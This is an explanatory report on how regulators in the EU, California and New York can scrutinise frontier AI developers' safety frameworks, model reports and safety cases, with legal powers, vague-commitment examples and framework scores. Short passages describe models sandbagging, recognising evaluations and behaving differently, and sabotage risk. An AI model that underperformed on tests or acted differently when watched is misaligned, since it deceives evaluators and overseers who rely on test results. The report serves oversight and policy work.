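# How governments can scrutinise frontier AI safety and security plans

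## What safety and security plans contain, and how they can mislead

A frontier AI safety and security plan describes how a company will find, measure and reduce the most severe risks of its AI models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure. These plans are written by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic published the first plan in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research centre GovAI. The plans were voluntary at first, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on them, so government officials now have to read them and judge how far to rely on them.

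Scrutinising a frontier AI safety and security plan is hard because the developer writes the rules for its own conduct, tests its own models and chooses which results to publish. Officials have to start from the company's account and work out the facts from it.

### The four documents

The safety framework is the broadest of these documents. It is a developer's company-wide plan for identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks. Anthropic calls its plan a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI calls its plan a preparedness framework, and the EU uses the term safety and security framework. A company may also have two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risk, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), added in May 2026, explains how its practices fit the new laws. The risks covered in the newer text include a model materially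 contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI warns that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. It also describes the newer text as the public summary of a framework it keeps for EU purposes, so the public and the regulator may be reading different documents.

A model report covers one model and is written by the developer around the time of release. It gives the test results, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for considering the release acceptable. It is mainly for regulators, and the public version is usually called a system card. OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revising a report sooner if it has reason to think the original justification no longer holds.

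Risk reports are wider in scope and assess how much risk a developer's models pose at a given time. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report covers all the company's released models, plus any internal-only models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports described. Staff experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. It must state how much risk remains after the safeguards and why the benefits justify that risk. The company shares a nearly complete version with employees and publishes a redacted one.

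In a safety case, a developer argues step by step that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and gives evidence for each step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arguments that safety cases usually rest on: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a safety case once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, and Google's own decision-makers are the first to read it.

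The argument from inability is the simplest of the three, but it weakens as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, rather than rely on that judgment alone.

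All of these documents change over time. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). To decide whether a company kept its commitments, an official needs to know which version was in force at the time.

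### The parts of a safety framework

The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023 and has compared them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine recurring parts and counts how many of twelve companies include each. The counts do not measure how good each part is, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

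| Part | What the developer sets down | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on what users can get the model to do | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
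| Capability elicitation | How it will avoid underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Each plan is built around the risks its developer chooses to cover. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Some developers add large-scale manipulation, or loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Cohere's list is quite different and includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. A risk that a company leaves out will probably get no threshold or test.

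For each risk, the developer then sets capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had run more tests and decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with suitable tools the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

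Tests give only indirect evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold. Developers cannot ethically measure whether a model helps a novice to release a pathogen, for example, so they use proxies such as exam questions, laboratory troubleshooting and simulated networks to break into. OpenAI decides in advance which scores may indicate that a model has reached a threshold. A low score helps to rule this out, but a high score does not prove it. OpenAI then adds expert testing and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google also sets alert thresholds to warn when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

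How much a test score means depends partly on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to get a model to perform at its best. Testers may give the model tools, several attempts or more computing time. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

Two other problems come from the model: sandbagging, where it performs below its true ability on a test, and evaluation awareness, where it recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

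There are two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. Deployment safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring use. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Costs that high give a company a reason to be vague in its plan about when a safeguard applies.

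Frameworks have moved furthest from simple promises in their conditions for pausing. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence of a lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Google also takes rivals into account, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if models already on the market are as capable and have few safeguards.

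GovAI defends Anthropic's change by arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. Stelling and colleagues worry that if developers measure themselves against each other, their standards could all fall together. Both points seem right. Conditions that depend on other developers also create a practical problem for officials, because checking them requires knowledge of the whole field, not just one company's documents.

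Finally, plans cover who decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and a separate trust must also approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision. Many frameworks are less definite, and Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who held the final decision or a veto.

### Four faults

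A safety document can be vague, incomplete, misleading or false. Any of these problems can arise without bad faith, and detecting each one takes a different kind of check.

A commitment is vague if no observation could show that the developer had breached it. Suppose a developer writes, "We will consider pausing training, as appropriate, if risks become serious." The model then produces three alarming test results and training continues. The developer has not breached its commitment, because it can always say that it considered a pause. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they scored used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions this important. OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" is also vague, because OpenAI could consult nobody and still comply.

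Readers can identify vague commitments through close reading alone, by trying to describe an event that would violate each one. Some vagueness reflects real uncertainty. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in much detail which tests and safeguards future models will need. But the law can also encourage vagueness. Because California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, a developer is safest publishing commitments that are impossible to violate.

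Incompleteness is harder to see, because every sentence in a framework can be precise and true even when the framework leaves something out. For example, a framework might set precise thresholds for biology and cyberattacks but omit models that the company uses internally for months before release. To notice the gap, a reader has to know what the framework should cover, from a statute, a checklist or experience of other frameworks.

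The EU's Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments for developers, asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. OpenAI's public summary names four such risks but sets out tiers for only three. For the fourth, harmful manipulation, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI is open about this, and the fuller framework may contain more, but a reviewer comparing the summary with the Code would still know to ask for the missing tiers.

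A misleading statement is true but leaves the reader believing something false. For example, a company might write in a model report, "The model solved 4% of our hacking tasks, far below our threshold of 50%." The figure is accurate, but the company omits that testers gave the model one attempt at each task and no tools, and that the model solves 60% with ten attempts and a code editor. To discover this, reviewers need access to the underlying evidence, including the test settings, the transcripts and the results the company did not publish.

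In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed weak elicitation in some of its own evaluations, which had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk of having substantially underestimated the model's capabilities to be low. Outsiders had reason to give the scores less weight only because Anthropic reported the weakness.

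A plan can mislead by making false statements. "Nobody can copy our model weights without approval from two colleagues" is false if forty engineers can copy them alone, and access records would show whether they can. A test by someone other than the developer is a better check for claims about the model or its safeguards, such as "our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons". But if a model hides an ability, which is called sandbagging, a company can sincerely but wrongly report that the ability is absent, and an outside tester may be fooled in the same way.

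Vague wording in a plan can also hide false claims. An official cannot show that "robust monitoring" was absent until someone has defined the phrase, so officials usually need to clarify vague sentences before they can identify false ones.

### What a regulator needs

To scrutinise these plans, a government body needs legal powers, skilled people, access to evidence and a procedure for acting on doubts. The invented example of a 4% hacking score shows why it needs all four.

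The body needs someone on its staff who knows enough about testing to ask how many attempts the model had. A generalist would probably compare the figure with the threshold and move on. The body also needs the power to make the developer answer, since the developer could otherwise decline. It would usually do this through an information request, a formal demand for documents or answers, with penalties for failing to respond or giving misleading replies.

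A written answer may have the same problem, so the official also needs the transcripts, or access to the model to test it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that redactions can be so extensive that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions".

Procedure gets the least attention of the four. Suppose the transcripts confirm the suspicion and the company plans to release the model in ten days. Somebody must have the authority to decide what happens next, a deadline for deciding, and a known set of options, such as asking a further question, ordering a retest or referring the case for enforcement. Without these, a body may judge the model correctly but have no effect on what the company does.

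Several kinds of evidence help show how much of this capacity governments have and how much they need. Legal texts set out what a regulator may demand. Studies that score published frameworks, and reviews of published safety cases, indicate how much can be learned from reading the documents alone. Reviewers with confidential access and independent testers have tried to learn more. Disputes and investigations show what happens when outsiders doubt a company's account. The record of other industries, staffing figures and proposals for new institutions help show who should do the work and with what resources.

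## What the laws in force let a regulator demand

If an official suspects that a company's hacking score is misleading, the EU AI Act provides legal routes to both the test records and the model itself. The California and New York laws rely mainly on publication. Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can sue those who break it or misdescribe the risks. California's law, SB 53, is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

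### The EU's powers over developers

The AI Act makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office does most of that work. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

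Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess the developer's compliance. The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains fully responsible for what they send.

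In the invented example of the 4% hacking score, suppose the Commission asks for every score on those tasks, with the number of attempts and the tools allowed. If the company again leaves out the 60% result, it risks a fine for supplying incomplete information, and the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

Article 92 lets the AI Office examine the model itself for two purposes. It can assess compliance if information requests have proved insufficient, so officials need a record of what they asked and what the replies lacked. It can also investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, without having to show that information requests fell short. The AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives before either type of examination.

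In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how the Commission's evaluations work. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. This can include every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially hinder the work, and the Commission can set minimum speeds, which matters if a test needs thousands of runs. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would track the evaluators, because the developer might otherwise learn which questions the regulator asks and prepare its next model for them.

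The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Past contracts do not automatically rule an expert out. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin, so a strict ban on experts with past contracts might leave few candidates.

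The Commission's power to order changes does not expressly cover the extra safety duties for models with systemic risk. Article 93 lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, whose duties, such as keeping technical documentation, apply to general-purpose models broadly. The article does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. On a plain reading, it cannot order a developer to redo a risk assessment just because the assessment is poor, though a court might read the article more broadly. On the plain reading, the Commission would have to evaluate the model, limit its sale or fine the developer instead.

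During a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, a developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may make these binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first find that the developer intentionally or negligently breached the Act, gave misleading or incomplete information, refused access or ignored a requested measure. The article sets no lower ceiling for failures over information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1%.

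Fining a developer is slow. The Commission must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, and give the developer access to the case file. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

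In urgent cases, the Commission's regulation allows it to take interim measures before it opens proceedings. If there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market. If a company plans to release a suspect model in ten days, this is probably the only formal power that could stop the release in time.

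In an official answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. Talks are probably quicker, but it is uncertain whether a provider could be fined for a misleading answer given in one, because Article 91 links that fine to formal requests. An official who intends to rely on an answer from these talks should ask for it again in a formal request.

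Officials may also get leads from businesses that build products on a model. These businesses can complain if they think the model's developer has broken the Act, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how.

### What signatories of the Code send, and when

The AI Office receives much of what it reads without making a formal request, because many leading developers have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent developer not to sign. Developers that have not signed must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission warns them in its guidelines to expect more information requests.

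Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office a complete, unredacted copy within five business days. The same deadline applies to updates. A company that uses all the time allowed could therefore deliver its first framework about a week before launch.

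Signatories must also submit a model report before release and update it as the risks change. It covers how the company identified and analysed the risks, what safeguards it applied and what external evaluators did. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the report must also specify how the developer intends the model to operate. Officials can compare this with how the model behaves in tests. The signatory decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must show the AI Office its reasoning, but does not need the office's approval to release the model.

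After release, signatories report serious incidents by set deadlines, within two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure. They also keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, so the Commission can ask for the evidence behind a report years later. The public may get only a high-level summary of the framework and the model report.

### California

SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers, *SB 53* (2025), records that legislators weakened the bill further before passing it. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added an exemption for statements made in good faith.

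The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, these companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally.

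The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act gives officials no procedure for obtaining that text, so its practical use is as evidence that a court could later order the company to hand over.

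Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests. The office must review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but the Act contains no similar duty to review the summaries.

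SB 53 also forbids frontier developers of any size from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. Neither ban covers a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief is no defence if the company had no reasonable basis for it.

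In a sandbagging case, a company that sincerely reported an ability as absent would probably avoid a penalty if its testing had been reasonable. The company with the 4% score would find it harder to argue that it acted in good faith, because it already had the 60% result.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller ones must also obey the ban on misleading statements.

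SB 53 does not create a power to demand documents or test a model. The attorney general would have to rely on investigative powers in other laws, or sue and seek documents through the court. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Their reports may be the most likely way for the state to learn that a company's published account is false.

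### New York

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with legislators, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the Act close to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's online code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

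The framework, the transparency report, the redaction rules and the ban on misleading statements all have close equivalents in California. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the two states' framework and transparency report duties identical. The wording differs slightly, however. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

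New York will also have a new, dedicated supervisory office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay the scheme's running costs. Each must file a statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change, naming its main owners and three contacts for the office's inquiries. The Act makes the first contact responsible for receiving questions, but sets no penalty for failing to answer them. A false answer about catastrophic risk could still breach the ban on misleading statements, because neither state limits that ban to published documents.

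Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They also need the office's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule for summaries of internal risk. The office's most useful power may be its authority to write rules, including rules that require developers to send it their frameworks. As in California, the attorney general can sue for penalties. The limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

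| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full document | The AI Office, from signatories of the Code; the Commission can request it from others | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps the unredacted text for five years | Nobody automatically; the office may make rules requiring developers to send frameworks |
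| Who may ask questions | The Commission, with fines for refusal or for incomplete or misleading replies | Nobody under SB 53; the attorney general must use other laws | The new office, but with no specific penalty for refusing to answer |
| Who may test the model | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | Nobody under SB 53 | Nobody under the RAISE Act |
| Proof needed for a penalty | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, bad information, refusal of access or failure to carry out a measure | A missing or inadequate document, an unreported incident, a breach of the developer's own framework, or a materially misleading statement outside the good-faith exemption | The same grounds as in California, with a framework that must go into detail |
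| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The legal work behind each power

An information request needs to be specific to be useful. If a lawyer writes, "Describe your approach to elicitation," the company can answer with generalities. A better request would be, "List every run of this test since 1 March, with the model version, the number of attempts, the tools available and the score." The reply is then incomplete if it leaves out any run. To write such a request, the lawyer needs help from someone who knows how developers run tests, and has to tie each item to a question about compliance.

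For an evaluation, the Commission's lawyers must turn the testers' needs into a decision that specifies the components, technical means and deadline. If the lawyers request only an ordinary interface to the model, the testers may be unable to switch off its safeguards. The lawyers must also check experts for conflicts of interest and bind them to confidentiality.

To negotiate corrective measures and binding commitments, the Commission needs people who can recognise an empty promise. If it closed a case because a company promised to "strengthen its monitoring", it would have almost nothing to enforce. Officials could check a more specific promise, such as one to monitor all internal use of a named model from a fixed date and report any gap within two days.

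To fine a developer, the Commission needs investigators who can reconstruct what the company knew and when. Proving negligence might depend on an internal message in which an engineer warned that a test was too weak. The Commission's lawyers must then give the developer enough of the file to defend itself while protecting business secrets, and be ready to argue the case in court.

California mainly needs trial lawyers who can show that a statement was misleading on a point that mattered and respond to the company's claim of good faith. They also need an archive of old frameworks to check a statement about compliance against the right version. New York needs the same skills and rule-writers who can define how much detail a framework must contain.

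### The incentive to write vague commitments

California lets a large developer decide what its framework promises and then penalises it for breaking the promise. The Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Suppose a company promises to run its cyberattack tests every three months on every model its staff use. If it runs one round two weeks late, it has broken its framework. A rival that promises to test "at appropriate intervals" and tests once a year has probably broken nothing. The attorney general can fine the first company more easily even though it tests far more often, so its lawyers may well advise it to copy the rival's wording.

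Developers probably have only a modest incentive to write vaguely. The penalty for a single violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Bad publicity from a lawsuit may worry companies more. The vague phrases that Stelling and colleagues found were in frameworks that developers wrote before SB 53 took effect, so fear of penalties cannot explain all the vagueness.

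Rules on minimum content push companies to disclose more, but California's are weak. A framework there must address internal use, but a single bland sentence on the subject might be enough to comply. New York's attorney general could argue that such a sentence does not describe anything "in detail", as that state's law requires.

The EU has the most demanding rules on what a framework must contain. Signatories of the Code must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not reached, and leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. They must also estimate when their models will pass the highest tier already reached. A signatory with vague tiers has departed from the Code even if it has kept every promise in its framework. The Commission fines developers for breaching the Act, so keeping a weak promise protects them less than it would in California.

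Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories also accept that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". This helps a regulator only if some developers set a high standard. If they all write loosely worded plans, each can argue that such plans are the state of the art.

Liability for misleading statements is another check on companies, covering what they tell customers, journalists and officials about catastrophic risk as well as what they write in their frameworks. A company that promises little in its framework therefore takes a legal risk if it boasts elsewhere that it tests every model for weapons risks before release. But vagueness protects companies here too, because American courts often treat general boasts as sales talk. A claim such as "we take safety extremely seriously" would probably be safe. The ban on misleading statements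 has more force when a company must publish specific facts, such as the test results that SB 53 requires it to summarise for each new model.

California's rule on changes also discourages companies from making a precise framework vaguer, because they have to publish the new wording and justify it, but it doesn't address frameworks that were vague from the start. Overall, SB 53 probably encourages some vagueness, since precise promises carry most of the legal risk and the content rules allow vague ones. New York's office could reduce the problem without a new law by writing rules that define "in detail" strictly enough to exclude phrases like "at appropriate intervals".

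## Studies that score published safety frameworks

Officials who want to write such rules, or to find a framework's weak points before sending an information request, can start with existing outside assessments. Several groups have graded the published frameworks without legal powers or confidential access. The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, where Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks.

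### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored every framework on every criterion, which produced 780 scores. The criteria form four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones it has not thought of yet. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it turns that into thresholds. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who makes and checks decisions.

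The possible scores are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%, and a framework gets 0% for a subject it never mentions. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One criterion is whether the framework states, in words if not in numbers, the most risk the company will accept. Meta received 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, received 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

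One researcher did a first pass on three of the groups, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. They read just over 100 pages of frameworks and published more than 100,000 words of reasons, quotations and suggested improvements. A regulator could repeat the exercise with a few staff. It could also start from the published reasons, since many of the low scores come with a passage worth asking about.

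| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
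| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding benchmark, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. The last row is more useful to an official because it shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If a company objects that a commitment is impractical, the official can often point to another company that has already made it.

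That argument has limits. Companies outside the leading five developers hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and companies with less capable models can more easily make ambitious promises. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and audit functions for decades, so most AI companies could adopt them now. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. It therefore seems reasonable for a regulator to insist on governance first and allow more experimentation in risk analysis.

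### The main gaps

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A complete definition states both the size of a harm and its likelihood, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. xAI refers to more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company gives a probability, so each can describe almost any remaining risk as acceptable.

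Similarly, no company sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as stopping 99% of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not already on their lists, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a "dedicated workstream" for this, but the version SaferAI scored does not.

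Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit, in which staff who are not responsible for managing a risk check the work of those who are. Commitments to outside review are more common. G42 promises an annual external audit and Anthropic a roughly annual one, but Anthropic limited its review to whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could approve a process that had reached the wrong answer. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so officials cannot assume that evaluators had that freedom when a model report cites external tests.

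Senior executives usually make the final decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can reject them or decide without the group. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's clauses by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and finds no demands. The paper reserves "demand" for something nobody can work around, a standard a company's own policy could hardly meet, so this finding is less damning than it sounds. The paper also treats OpenAI's removal of its "medium" risk label as encouragement to release medium-risk models, which seems to read too much into the change.

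Sorting clauses this way is still a good habit for officials. A clause that only allows a safety measure gives the regulator nothing to enforce, even if it is prominent in the text. Even a clause that appears to require something can be ambiguous, as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex later showed.

### Rewriting one vague sentence

Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", meaning monitoring after a model's release. If a user found a reliable way past the safeguards and got help with a weapon, the company could leave its safety case unchanged for a year without breaking its word. The word "may" creates no duty, and nobody has to decide whether an update is necessary.

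The sentence lacks a clear trigger, a required action, a deadline and a named decision-maker. An official could fill the gaps like this:

| Missing part | Existing words | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "if deemed necessary" | Someone shows the company a repeatable way past a safeguard that the safety case relies on |
| Action | "may be updated" | Decide in writing whether the safety case still holds, and revise it if it does not |
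| Deadline | None | Seven days for the decision, 30 days for the revision |
| Decision-maker | None | The chief safety officer, who sends any revision to the board |

The invented replacement would read: "If anyone shows us a repeatable way past a safeguard that a safety case relies on, our chief safety officer will decide in writing within seven days whether the case still holds. If it does not, the officer will send the board a revised case within 30 days."

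The company would now break its commitment if it learned of a repeatable method on 3 March and had no written decision by the end of 10 March. An official would need only the report of the method and the written decision to check this.

The rewritten sentence states who must decide and by when. A company can settle both even while the science is uncertain, without knowing which safeguards future models will need.

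Choosing what triggers the duty is harder. If any trivial bypass counts, the officer will receive too many reports to handle, and if only a catastrophic one counts, the duty may never apply. The company could also decide within seven days that an indefensible safety case is acceptable, but the regulator could then challenge a dated decision made by a named person.

Regulators will rarely be able to redraft a company's framework, but they can ask the company about each gap in it. In an information request, they might ask, "Who decides whether a safety case needs updating? On what dates since release has that person considered it, and what did they decide?"

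### Commitments that weakened between versions

Google DeepMind's earlier version of the same sentence, from February 2025, was firmer. It said that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. That version still had no deadline, but making no updates at all would have broken it.

Stelling and colleagues found several other changes between the two versions. The older one gave twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, while the newer one refers only to "historical rates". The newer version also replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind added its allowance for rivals' models in the same revision.

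xAI made similar changes between its draft of February 2025 and its final framework that August. The draft committed the company to external red-teaming of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. In the final version, xAI "may" notify law enforcement, and the commitment to external testing of safeguards is gone.

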